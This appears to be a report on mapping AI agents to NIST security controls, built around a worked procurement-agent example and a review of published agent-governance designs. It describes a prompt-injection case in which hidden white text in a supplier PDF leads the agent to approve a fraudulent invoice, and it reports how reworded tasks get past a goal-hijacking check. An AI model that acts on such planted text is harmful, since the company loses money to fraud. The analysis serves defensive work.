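Each row needs a stated reason, so that another expert can challenge it. NIST suggests mapping a representative sample first and having other experts review it before mapping the rest, which reduces individual bias. For an agent, the sample should include the difficult parts, such as memory and tool calls, because reviewers would learn little from easy ones such as login accounts.

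Each row also needs a verdict on the mechanism, and Cuneo and colleagues use four. A mechanism is sufficient if evidence shows that it works for the stated version, scope and workload. It is partially sufficient if it has known limits, as when the company's checking service covers calendar requests but not mail searches. It is absent if nothing meets the requirement. It is "not yet demonstrated" if, for example, the company has bought a filter for hidden instructions but never tried it on this agent. Many tables would list that untested filter as a control in place. Where something is missing, the mapper records the unmet requirement, who is responsible, what evidence would close the gap and how the gap affects deployment.

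Finally, the mapper lists the controls that match no part of the agent, and the agent's components and behaviours that match no control. A control may be unmatched because it does not apply, because somebody else (such as a cloud provider) is responsible for it, or because the organisation has neglected it. An agent's behaviour can also be unmatched. For example, if the meeting agent misunderstands the request and invites the wrong supplier, no access control has failed, because the agent used only permissions it should have. Scarfone and her co-authors also recommend going through the pairs again in the opposite direction, since this sometimes turns up relations that the first pass missed.

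### The OLIR catalogue

NIST's National Online Informative References (OLIR) programme collects finished mappings in a public catalogue. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) explain in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* that each entry relates a NIST publication, the "focal document", to a "reference document", which may come from anyone. NIST checks that the entry follows the required format and opens it to public comment for 30 days.

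That review doesn't always cover the content. If NIST does not own the reference document, the entry is "unilateral", and NIST has not validated the mapping. An entry is "bilateral" if NIST owns the reference document and either wrote the mapping or validated it and agreed it with the developer. NIST generally prefers bilateral entries, mappings by a document's owner, and mappings that state the type of relation. In February 2026 the team behind P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for managing software supply chain risks, announced that the programme had accepted its crosswalk to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. NIST does not own P-SSCRM, so by these definitions the crosswalk is unilateral. Keller and her co-authors also state that using the catalogue's mappings does not show that an organisation complies with a document.

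### Why chained mappings fail

The catalogue has a tool that relates two documents through a third. For example, requirement 3.4.1 in SP 800-171, the publication for defence contractors, is related to CM-8, the SP 800-53 control on keeping an inventory of system components. Four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework are also related to CM-8, so a contractor who wants to know how requirement 3.4.1 relates to the framework can start with those four instead of reading all of it. But Keller and colleagues warn that such derived relations are neither verified nor authoritative, and that meeting one item does not mean meeting the other.

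Suppose document A covers points 1 and 2, document B covers points 2 and 3, and document C covers points 3 and 4. A and B share point 2, and B and C share point 3, so each pair should get a row in the mapping. A and C share no points, but anyone who follows the rows from A to B to C will conclude that they are related.

The same thing can happen with lists that people use for AI agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the main risks of applications built on language models. One is "Unbounded Consumption", which occurs when users or attackers can run a model without limit. It covers runaway costs (point 1) and copying a model through huge numbers of queries (point 2). MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". It covers copying a model through queries (point 2) and recovering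 private information about its training data (point 3). SP 800-53 has a control called SI-19, De-identification, which requires organisations to remove personal details from datasets. This helps protect people whose details appear in the training data (point 3) or in any other dataset the organisation holds (point 4).

Both neighbouring pairs are reasonable, but the full chain lists removing names from a dataset as a safeguard against runaway costs. A company that relied on it could run an agent with no spending limit and still show a control for that risk.

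Some chains hold. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. If A overlaps with B and B is a subset of C, then A overlaps with C. But a plain crosswalk doesn't record which relation applies, so nobody can tell whether its chains are sound. The kind of relation may also change along a chain. For example, the OWASP risk and the ATLAS technique both describe harm, whereas a control makes harm less likely.

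Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, show a more careful way to build a chain. They link ATLAS techniques to ATLAS's own mitigations, and those mitigations to controls that an assessor scores from 0 to 3 against evidence such as configuration files and build logs. People had to write the second link because the mitigations are too general to check directly. That link is stored with the copy of ATLAS they used and the scoring rules, and a program computes from them how feasible each attack is. The same scores and settings always produce the same result, which a reader can trace back to the evidence, but any mistake in the link that people wrote would also recur every time.

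### How much do two mappers agree?

Since interpretation differs from person to person, the obvious check is to have two people map the same items independently and compare. The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which they agree, but some of that agreement would come about by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose two mappers look at 100 pairs, each made up of an agent component and a control, and each mapper marks half of the pairs "related". If they chose at random, they would both say "related" for a quarter of the pairs and both say "unrelated" for another quarter, so p_e is 0.5. If they agree on 80 pairs, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better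 than chance. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled arguments from US court decisions, reproduces the widely used Landis and Koch scale, on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

Raw agreement is misleading in real mappings because most pairs are unrelated. Suppose two mappers each mark 10 of the 100 pairs as related, and they choose entirely different ones. They agree on none of the rows that would appear in the table, but their raw agreement is 80% because both marked the other 80 pairs as unrelated. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

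Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label dominates. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents stay within their limits, an AI judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with human reviewers on improper file reading but −0.01 on tampering with the computer's settings. The paper attributes most such low scores to the rarity of violations. Chance agreement was close to 1, so a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero even though the judge and the reviewers agreed on most cases. A mapping study should therefore report raw agreement, kappa, and how many of the related pairs both mappers found.

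### Mapping with language models

A language model can fill in a complete mapping in minutes, with a plausible reason in every row. Those reasons make mistakes hard to see, so it is important to know how often the rows are right.

*Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) tested an LLM on 20 of the 243 controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The model sorted the controls by what each does to manage risk, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. It agreed with a human expert at a kappa of 0.847, which is very high on the usual scale. Kappa was 0.924 when three runs of the model were compared together with the expert, but this is weaker evidence of agreement with the expert because three of the four raters were the same model.

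The model did worse on the other tests. Voicu wrote eight pairs of descriptions with nearly the same words, in which one control assesses a threat and the other resists it, and the model told only three pairs apart. For an agent, the difference is between logging a suspicious tool call and blocking it. When Voicu rephrased descriptions without changing their meaning, the model kept its answer in 79% of cases. It matched only 7 of 11 answers that Voicu derived from published crosswalks (kappa 0.463). Voicu got those answers by chaining crosswalks together, so they may themselves be wrong.

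Voicu argues that a model should be judged against how well experts agree with each other. If three analysts reach an agreement of only 0.65 on a difficult task, it is unreasonable to demand 0.90 from the model. But the experiment had only one expert, so it couldn't measure agreement between experts. Its 20 controls are enough to show that a high average may hide failures on difficult cases, but too few to give a reliable error rate.

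Two other studies tested related tasks. *Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026) had several models draft security profiles, which list the controls a system needs and how to adapt them, under Ukrainian rules. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the expert's decision in 75% of cases, and 15% of its controls needed only minor edits. ChatGPT Thinking 5.4 asked the user for clarification more often, which left fewer rows finished but may be better when the documents are unclear. *ReCon* (2026) compared eight freely downloadable models with a consensus of human experts on the 93 controls of ISO 27002. It made 26,784 evaluations across 288 combinations of model, prompt and method of finding relevant text. Saving computing power somewhat reduced agreement with the experts. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier,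 and newer ones may do better.

Another approach is to let the model propose relations and have ordinary software check them. In *AspisAI* (2026), the software accepts a proposal only if both identifiers exist, the type of relation is allowed, and the relation is consistent with the references NIST has published. It flags the rest as probably made up. This reliably catches invented control numbers, but it would also reject correct relations that NIST has not published, and there are likely to be many of these for agents.

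Such checks need documents that a program can read. NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a standard way to write controls and assessments as structured data, and offers the whole SP 800-53 catalogue in it. A program can then look up whether a control exists in Release 5.2.0 or find what changed since the last release. However, NIST writes one of the new enhancements as SI-02(07), while many people would write SI-2(7), and software that compares the text exactly will treat them as two different controls. OSCAL also does not specify what a control means for an agent. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish configuration settings, which a machine can interpret without ambiguity, from requirements in ordinary prose, which need human judgement.

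NIST has begun to advise organisations on using AI for this kind of work. Its draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) contains sample prompts for reviewing an organisation's policies against the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), describing its current security, and describing the security it wants. Readers can try the prompts on the documents of a fictional bank. NIST released the draft on 19 August with a comment period until 15 October, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*.

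The prompt for describing current security is a good template for mapping an agent. It tells the AI to use only the attached documents, cite the requirement or risk behind each entry, and say when the documents do not address an outcome. The AI must also list the entries that rest on a written procedure rather than observed practice. For the meeting agent, this would separate a policy that limits calendar access from a case where the service refused a request.

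NIST wants qualified people to review every AI-assisted mapping. Until an expert has validated a relation, it should carry the status "proposed" or "derived" and keep its identifiers and source. NIST also suggests comparing the results of several AI tools, though tools that learned from similar texts may make the same mistake. A separate guide to the framework's references, finalized on 25 August (NIST, 2026), includes more examples of using AI with reference data. NIST says in the draft that AI can cut the time needed for the first version of a profile from weeks to hours, but it does not report how many of the resulting rows an expert would have to correct.

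## What does the mapping of a single agent look like?

The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance, which is the purchasing agent from the confused-deputy example, is a good full example because its access is too broad in several ways. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool gains all the agent's privileges in the financial systems, email and contracts. In the guidance's scenario, other agents also come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

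The agencies do not connect this scenario to SP 800-53 and give no figures for it, so the choice of controls below, the company's setup and all the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the low-risk tool is a converter that turns suppliers' PDF files into text for the model. The agent holds 40 permissions through one permanent key, and the converter runs with the same key. When the company reviews the agent's work, it finds that the agent needs only nine permissions. Six let it read the procurement mailbox, the supplier register, contracts, purchase orders, delivery records and invoices. The other three let it draft purchase orders, send mail to registered suppliers, and approve invoices of up to 10,000 dollars. The 31 permissions it doesn't need include changing contracts, editing suppliers' bank details and opening other departments' mailboxes. Nobody decided that the agent should have these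 permissions, which came with the broad roles the company assigned to it.

### Eight controls and what they mean for the agent

The mapping uses eight controls from Release 5.2.0, the current version of the catalogue. For these eight, NIST changed only the list of related controls under IR-4 in that release. The requirement text stayed the same, so an older mapping still cites the right wording for them.

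| Control | Requirement in plain words | Meaning for the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | The system enforces the access rules that the organisation has approved | The finance, mail and contract systems refuse any action outside the agent's permissions, whatever the model outputs |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access their tasks require | The agent keeps nine permissions of 40, and the converter can open only the file it has to convert |
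| AU-10, Non-repudiation | The system provides irrefutable evidence of who, or which process, performed the actions the organisation lists | Investigators can trace each approval and each message to this agent, not to a shared account |
| IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | The services and applications the organisation lists prove who they are before they communicate | The agent, the converter and the finance system each have an identity and check the others' |
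| IR-4, Incident Handling | The organisation can prepare for incidents, detect and analyse them, contain them and recover | Staff can suspend the agent, revoke its credentials and find the payments it made |
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | The system monitors and controls communications at its outer edge and at key points inside | The agent and the converter reach outside networks only through a gateway |
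| SI-10, Information Input Validation | The system checks the validity of the inputs the organisation lists | Software checks supplier files, and the text the converter produces, before either enters the prompt |
| SR-3, Supply Chain Controls and Processes | The organisation has a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in its supply chain, and documents its safeguards | Somebody examines the converter, and each new version of it, before the agent uses it |

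For AC-3, the table gives the agent its own authorizations, narrower than those of the staff it works for. An agent that inherited a finance director's access would need a different row.

Three of the controls depend heavily on blanks that each organisation fills in: which actions AU-10 covers, which services IA-9 covers and which inputs SI-10 covers. According to NIST, an assessor then judges the control against the completed statement. If the company's entry for SI-10 lists only the forms on its website, the control can pass assessment while supplier files go into the prompt unchecked. For cloud services in Class D, its most demanding baseline, FedRAMP has partly filled in the AU-10 blank. Its entry in *Audit and Accountability (AU)* covers at least adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data, which includes everything the procurement agent does to an invoice.

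A team that maps only the controls in its baseline may never consider some of these eight. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* and *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, reference pages that reproduce the current catalogue, list AC-3 and SC-7 in all three baselines and AC-6 in the upper two. AU-10 is only in Class D, and IA-9 does not appear in grokify's *IA*, a list of the identity controls in NIST's high baseline. AU-10 and IA-9 both help establish which software did what. That question is central to the scenario because the attacker acts under the agent's name.

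### Mechanisms, evidence and gaps

The second half of the mapping describes the mechanism the company would build, the evidence an assessor would ask to see, how the mechanism relates to the control, and the risks the control would not address.

| Control | Mechanism | Evidence | Relation | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3 | A service outside the model checks every tool call against the agent's permissions | Log of a test in which the agent tried to change a contract and the service refused | Integral to | Harmful actions that the agent has permission to take |
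| AC-6 | The company removes 31 permissions, sets a limit of 10,000 dollars per invoice and reviews the rest every quarter | List of permissions with a business reason for each; record of the last review | Integral to | Misuse of the nine that remain |
| AU-10 | The agent signs each action with its own key, and the records go to storage that nobody can edit | A signed record with identity, action and time; a failed attempt to delete it | Example of | Whether the action was right, and who influenced it |
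| IA-9 | Each component has its own identity, and a 15-minute credential replaces the permanent key | List of identities; log of a refused call with an expired credential | Example of | A genuine component that an attacker controls |
| IR-4 | Staff have a switch that suspends the agent and a procedure for revoking credentials and recalling payments | Report of a drill, with the time from alarm to shutdown | Integral to | Incidents that nobody notices |
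| SC-7 | A gateway allows connections only to listed addresses, and the converter has no network access | Gateway rules; log of a blocked connection | Example of | Harmful content that arrives by a permitted route, such as supplier mail |
| SI-10 | Software checks file type, size and required fields, and a filter searches for hidden instructions | List of covered inputs; results of tests with poisoned files, including the misses | Example of | Well-formed files with false content |
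| SR-3 | The company keeps a list of approved tools and versions and turns off automatic updates | Assessment of the converter's maker; comparison of installed and approved versions | Example of | Weaknesses that the assessment missed |

The relation types are the supportive ones from NIST's method, and they do not measure how much protection a mechanism gives.

Most of these mechanisms follow the recommendations of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and each tool to come from an approved list of versions that the organisation regularly verifies. In the October practices on incidents in training and evaluation, the agencies recommend a similar, monitored gateway and strict lists of permitted network addresses, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports.

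The 15-minute credential shows why a row needs more than a control number. IA-9 covers proof of identity but sets no lifetime for credentials, so a permanent key would satisfy it if the key identified one service. The short lifetime comes from the Five Eyes guidance. A thief who copies a permanent key can use it until somebody notices, while a copied 15-minute credential soon stops working. But an attacker who controls a running component doesn't need to copy anything, since the component receives a fresh credential with each request. The converter's separate identity, which carries almost no permissions, is the change that helps against that attack. myctrl.tools, a reference site on the catalogue, lists other ways to identify services, including code signing and provenance graphs that trace where software came from.

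Evidence for AU-10 is also easy to overrate. UpGuard's *AU-10*, a guide by a company that assesses vendors' security, recommends looking for records that bind an identity, an action and a time together. In UpGuard's view, signed records do not meet the control's intent if administrators can delete or modify them undetected. Even perfect records would have limited use in the scenario, because non-repudiation protects against people who later deny having sent or approved something, as Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation* explains. When an attacker manipulates the agent, the record that the agent approved the payment is still true. To learn why the agent approved it, investigators also need the request and the documents that entered the prompt, so the agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

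Other teams in the company probably already run the incident process and the network gateway, and the agent's owner could inherit both. NIST calls these common controls. They save money, but NIST warns against assuming that an inherited control fits just because its identifier matches. The company's incident team may have implemented IR-4 for stolen laptops but not know how to suspend an agent. An assessor would want to see that the agent's owner and the incident team had agreed on who does what.

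Suppose an attacker repeats the original attack with all eight mechanisms in place, trying to take over the converter by hiding malicious code in an update. The company has turned off automatic updates, so the code reaches the converter only if it gets through the review. If it does, the converter cannot connect to the attacker's server, and it cannot open a contract or approve a payment because it no longer runs with the agent's key. It can still change the text of the invoices it passes to the model.

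### Mapped, implemented and tested

Filling in the two tables takes a few days, while building the mechanisms takes months. Suppose the company examines its progress halfway through.

It has fully implemented three rows. The checking service runs (AC-3), the 31 surplus permissions are gone (AC-6), and the new identities and credentials work (IA-9). It has tested the first two by having the agent attempt actions outside its nine permissions, but nobody has yet tested the third with an expired credential.

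The controls in the other five rows are partly in place. The agent signs its approvals but not its emails, and one administrator can still delete the records (AU-10). The incident plan has no procedure for suspending an agent (IR-4). The gateway covers the agent but not the converter (SC-7). The company has bought a filter for hidden instructions but has not switched it on (SI-10). The converter still updates itself (SR-3).

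| Measure | Meaning | What somebody needs to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped | The row names a control and relates it to the agent | The catalogue and a description of the design | 8 of 8, or 100% |
| Fully implemented | The mechanism runs in this system, with the full scope stated in the row | The system's settings and the people who run it | 3 of 8, or 37.5% |
| Tested | Somebody has tried to make the mechanism fail and recorded the result | The running system, permission to attack it, and time | 2 of 8, or 25% |

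All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first would misunderstand the system. The mapping is complete, but the converter, the kind of tool the attacker used in the scenario, still connects freely to the internet and installs its own updates.

Published mappings usually give only the first figure, because the author can work it out from documents. The other two describe one installation at one time, and a mapping for general use isn't tied to a single installation. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) FedRAMP 5 Low* (2026) relates FedRAMP controls to the framework's own. Its rows give a type of relation, such as "subset of" or "intersects with", and a number for its strength, such as 5 or 10. Thousands of companies could use those rows, and each would have a different share of the controls in place.

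Companies that know the other two figures have reasons to keep them private. A list of untested safeguards would help an attacker, and 100% is a better figure to show customers than 25%. The figures also go out of date quickly, since one change to the agent's tools can change a row from implemented back to partial.

The 100% is also easier to reach than it looks, because the mapper decides how many rows there are. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements in the catalogue, so the eight rows cover less than 1% of it. Most of the others have little to do with a procurement agent, but the figure would still be 100% if the mapper had left out an important one. The middle figure also depends on how the company counts partial rows. If it counted each one as half, it would report 5.5 of 8, or about 69%, without doing any more work.

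A row can count as tested even if the mechanism failed the test, and a pass covers only the version and actions tested. Formal assessors use set procedures to examine the separate question of whether a mechanism produces the result the organisation wants.

Counting permissions can mislead in a similar way. The company has removed 31 of 40 permissions, or 77.5%, but it may not have removed 77.5% of the risk. The nine that remain include the permission to approve invoices, which is worth more to a thief than many of the others combined.

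### A false invoice for 9,500 dollars

Suppose the company has all eight mechanisms running, and each has passed its tests. A dishonest supplier, already on the register, emails a PDF invoice for 9,500 dollars of consulting that never took place. The PDF also contains a sentence in white text on a white background, which says that the finance department has confirmed the work by telephone and that the delivery record is missing because of a system fault.

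The converter works correctly and includes the hidden sentence in the text. The model processes the invoice, finds no delivery record, finds an explanation for the missing record, and outputs an approval. The amount is below the $10,000 limit, so the checking service lets the approval through, and the finance system pays the supplier's registered account.

Several of the controls limit what the supplier can gain. AC-3 and AC-6 would have stopped the agent from acting on a hidden sentence that asked for $50,000, new bank details or a change to the contract. SC-7 keeps the agent from sending company files to an unlisted server. It doesn't prevent every leak, because the agent is allowed to read contracts and write to registered suppliers. A differently worded sentence could ask it to email the supplier a competitor's prices.

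AU-10 and IR-4 help once somebody suspects fraud. Staff can use the records to see which invoices the agent approved for this supplier, and can suspend the agent while they check the rest. IA-9 and SR-3 make little difference here, since every component is genuine and works as it should.

The 10,000-dollar limit also applies to each invoice separately, so ten false invoices of 9,500 dollars from one supplier would cost the company 95,000 dollars. A monthly cap of 20,000 dollars per supplier would stop the third invoice. The company could add such a cap under AC-6, but the control's text does not require it.

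None of the eight controls detects the false invoice, because each compares something with a rule about access, identity, routes, formats or versions, and the invoice breaks none of them. It is false only because the consulting never happened. SI-10 comes closest to catching it, since a filter might notice white text on a white page, and the company should certainly look for that. But the supplier could instead write "Completion confirmed by telephone with your finance team" in ordinary black letters. That sentence contains no instruction, and honest suppliers write similar ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

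Companies have long guarded against this problem by comparing each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. In the example the model makes the comparison, so a sentence in the invoice could influence it. A short conventional program that refused every invoice without a delivery record would have stopped this one. The company could list such a program under AC-3, as a rule for approvals, or under SI-10, as a check on content. Neither control specifically requires it, so whether the company has one depends on the person who fills in the row knowing how invoice fraud works.

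The company's incident team might also struggle to classify the case. Because the supplier manipulated the agent, it looks like an ordinary security incident, not an "SI control incident" as defined in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026). If an honest supplier had instead sent an invoice for 950 dollars and the agent had misread it as 9,500, the same eight controls would have let the payment through. That case might fit neither definition, because there would be no attacker and the agent would have stayed within its limits. Staff who open a case only when one of the definitions applies would then miss it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised the general problem that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs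 and unsafe decisions.

A single-agent mapping also leaves out the part of the agencies' scenario in which other agents had come to rely on the procurement agent. If a second agent pays whatever the first approves, or uses past approvals to decide which suppliers are reliable, the false invoice affects agents outside the system the company mapped. The mapper should at least record those agents as dependents.

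### Human approval and reversible payments

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person approve actions in advance when errors would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. The procurement agent could draft an order without approval because a person can delete the draft, but it would need a person's sign-off to approve an invoice because money is hard to recover once paid.

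The safeguard's effectiveness depends on who reviews the invoice. A finance clerk would probably approve a tidy invoice from a known supplier for an amount below the limit, but the employee who supposedly ordered the consulting knows whether it happened. The most effective version of the safeguard therefore sends each invoice to the person who requested the goods or services and shows them the original document next to the agent's summary, because the summary alone would repeat any errors caused by the hidden sentence.

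On a strict reading, an agent and one employee would not meet AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, the enhancement in the catalogue that looks like a match, because NIST describes it as approval by two authorized individuals. FedRAMP includes it in none of its baselines, so a company that maps only required controls would miss it. NIST adds that organisations should consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and should weigh the danger of delay where public safety requires an immediate response. The delay hardly matters for office supplies, but it could matter more than the fraud for a hospital whose agent reorders oxygen at night.

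The main drawback of human approval is the staff time it takes. Suppose the company receives 600 invoices a month and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all takes 50 hours, nearly a third of a full-time job, and the company probably bought the agent to save this work. Checking every invoice also encourages the careless approvals that Fisher and Galluzzo warned about. If only the 90 invoices above 5,000 dollars need approval, the checks take seven and a half hours, but the supplier can avoid them by sending two false invoices for 4,750 dollars each.

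Making actions reversible covers some of what the reviewers miss. The agencies recommend designing agents so that people can audit and reverse their actions. They also recommend rollback, but this returns an agent to earlier, known-good behaviour and does not recover money. For payments, the practical equivalent is a delay. If the finance system holds each approved payment for 48 hours and notifies the employee named on the order, that employee can stop a false one before the money leaves. The delay also gives people more time to respond to agent failures, which participants in the NIST workshop warned may unfold faster than human responders can react.

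The hold makes honest suppliers wait two days longer, causes late fees on invoices that arrive close to their due date, and requires someone to read the notifications. It does nothing for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a competitor's prices, so those still need approval beforehand. The agencies accept such drawbacks, advising organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature.

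The company could also remove the last of the agent's nine permissions. The agent would then collect and compare the documents, draft the orders and prepare each invoice, and an employee would approve the payment. The false invoice could still fool the employee, but the supplier would have to deceive a person as well as a model. Employees would have to spend time on payment decisions again, but the company would keep most of the time the agent saves on paperwork.

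## How have researchers mapped agent designs to government frameworks?

The mapping of the procurement agent stopped where other agents began to rely on its output. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) starts at that point. It covers agents that hand work to one another across organisations, and matches a design for controlling them to 20 controls from SP 800-53. At least six such mappings appeared between October 2025 and August 2026. Each is a small part of a paper that mainly proposes a security design or tool, so the authors have a stake in the result. The mappings differ most in how specific the matches are and in whether anyone tested the mechanisms behind them.

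### Twenty controls for a chain of agents

In Patil's example, an intake agent at one federal agency passes a benefits claim to a contractor's records agent, which queries a medical database at a cloud provider. The results go to a decision agent at a second agency, which recommends denying the claim because of a misread laboratory value. Officials would then have to find out who let the records agent query the database and at which step the value was misread.

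In Patil's design, an agent can delegate a task only with a signed token from a central Delegation Authority Service. The token records which agent is delegating to which, the permitted actions, the purpose, the SP 800-53 controls that apply and an expiry time. It also contains a hash of the previous token, which reveals whether anyone has altered that token. The tokens form a "delegation chain" that leads back to the person who made the first request. The service must enforce seven properties of this chain.

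| Property | Rule |
|---|---|
| P1, authority narrowing | An agent can pass on only permissions that it holds itself |
| P2, intent preservation | The task an agent hands over still fits the person's original request |
| P3, policy preservation | The controls attached at the start stay attached at every later step; a new organisation can add its own |
| P4, forensic reconstruction | Investigators can trace any action back to the person who started the chain |
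| P5, cascade containment | After the service detects a violation, only a limited number of further actions can happen, and none with high-risk tools |
| P6, scope-action conformance | An agent can make only the software calls listed in its token |
| P7, output conformance | An agent can return only permitted types of output |

Suppose the records agent is only permitted to read records. If it tries to send data to an outside address, P6 blocks the call because it isn't on the list. If it makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, P7 blocks the output because the token allows only record data, summaries and counts. P7 checks an output's label but not its content, so a biased recommendation labelled as an eligibility result would pass, as Patil acknowledges.

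Six of the properties are design guarantees, which hold only if programmers build the service correctly. Patil checked them with a program that explored 2.7 million states of a formal model of the service and found no violation. This is good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about the prototype's roughly 350 lines of code.

Patil selected every control whose scope touches an operation on the chain, such as issuing a token, calling a tool or tracing an action, and left out those that concern only people or network equipment. This produced 20 controls in nine families. Each row of the table gives the control's number, its name, an interpretation for agents and the part of the design that implements it. The whole row for AC-4 is "AC-4", "Info Flow", "No PII to low-trust agent" and "P1" (PII is personally identifiable information). The table has no column for evidence or for the type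 of relation.

The AC-4 row is not justified, because P1 compares only the permissions of two agents, not how trustworthy the second one is. A records agent that is allowed to read medical files could pass that permission to a contractor's badly secured agent without violating P1. In a later passage on zero trust, Patil credits the control of information flow to P3 instead. Patil's selection rule also seems to admit more controls than the table contains. For example, AU-10 (Non-repudiation) has no row, although tracing actions is one of the operations in the rule.

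Patil tested the design on 516 scenarios from 13 areas of federal work, including 150 attacks and 366 ordinary tasks. P6 alone stopped 130 of the attacks and P7 stopped the other 20, with no false alarms. However, neither property appears in the table of NIST controls, so the perfect score provides little evidence about the table's 20 rows.

The score also depends on who wrote the attacks. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges building the attack categories so that P2, P6 or P7 could catch them. Further tests, including 45 attacks that used tricks such as disguised file paths, also produced no successful attack. Patil still considers a benchmark built by outside adversaries stronger evidence.

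### Why goal hijacking is only partly covered

A second table in *SentinelAgent* covers ten agent risks from OWASP. Patil rates eight as fully covered (nine in the text), memory poisoning as "detect + prevent", and goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, as partial. The defence against goal hijacking is P2, which has to judge the meaning of ordinary language.

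P2 works in three steps. A filter first searches the task description for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the task contradicts the original request. If it finds a contradiction, a third step overrides that verdict when the description contains harmless words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones. The override prevents many false alarms, but it also lets an attacker who knows the rule easily evade the check.

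The ready-made language model recognised only 1.7% of malicious descriptions. After Patil trained it on 190 examples of government tasks, it recognised 88.3% of those in examples held back from training. Patil's results table also lists 88.3% for the trained model on the 150 benchmark attacks, but that would be 132.45 attacks, which isn't a whole number, so the figure was probably carried over from the other test. In a stress test with skilfully reworded descriptions, 20 of 23 attacks got past P2.

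Some descriptions are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Patil's examples include "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean community support or a sale of data to insurers. P6 and P7 limit the damage, but an attacker who stays within the permitted calls and output types would succeed.

The partial rating is fair, but Patil applies it only to the OWASP table. AU-6 (audit review), PM-25 (insider threat) and SI-4 (system monitoring) are three rows of the NIST table that also depend on P2. Nothing in that table distinguishes them from AC-6 (least privilege), which a simple comparison of permissions can enforce every time.

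### Matching a design to whole functions

Two other designs are mapped to the AI Risk Management Framework, but only at the level of its four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which companies can run agents. Every action that reaches outside the platform goes through one gateway, a registry records each agent's identity and abilities, and a second model re-examines the plans of high-risk agents. A kill switch can cut off an agent's network access.

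Huang and colleagues sort these features into six groups and match each group to one function, along with articles of the EU AI Act and clauses of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. They match the gateway, the registry and a threat model to Map. For that group, the evidence column of their table cites only a section and a figure of the paper, which describe the design. An assessor would want the gateway's settings or a log of a refused call. The paper reports no test results.

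Further tables divide dozens of activities among ten roles, which would help a company decide who does what. One role is the orchestrator, the software agent that operates the kill switch. It is responsible for setting the thresholds at which the switch acts, and executives are accountable for the result. This is odd under Govern, the function concerned with human accountability. A separate checklist for OWASP's ten risks of language-model applications omits numbers 3 and 8 and adds three risks, numbered 11 to 13, from papers that some of the team had written.

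*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents Rel(AI)Build, a system that governs coding agents through the text files that tell them how to behave. Madatha found that only 31 of 6,145 such files in public GitHub repositories declared permissions. Rel(AI)Build assigns each agent one of five permission levels, blocks commands known from past attacks, and requires agents to work in fixed phases with human reviews.

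The two designs reflect opposite views of what can serve as a control. Huang and colleagues use a language model to translate laws and standards into machine-readable rules. Madatha argues that one unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control for another, and builds the checks from ordinary code. This is one of the main disagreements in agent security, but the two designs look much the same in a table of four functions.

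*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also covers the four functions, in a longer crosswalk. Three mappings to the same framework make it possible to check whether similar mechanisms are assigned to the same part of it.

| Mechanism | AAGATE | Rel(AI)Build | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and commands | Map (gateway) | Govern (permission levels), Map (blocked commands), Manage (enforcement of permissions) | Map (tool list), Manage (restricting a tool) |
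| Human approval | Govern (approval gates), Manage (handling of incidents) | Govern (review gates) | Govern (approval path), Manage (approval of an action) |
| Audit logs | Govern | Govern (the log), Measure (checking it for tampering) | No row under the four functions |

All of these placements are defensible, because deciding who may use a tool is governance, listing the tools is mapping, and blocking a call is management. But in SP 800-53, limits on tools would mostly belong under AC-3 and AC-6, where an assessor could test them.

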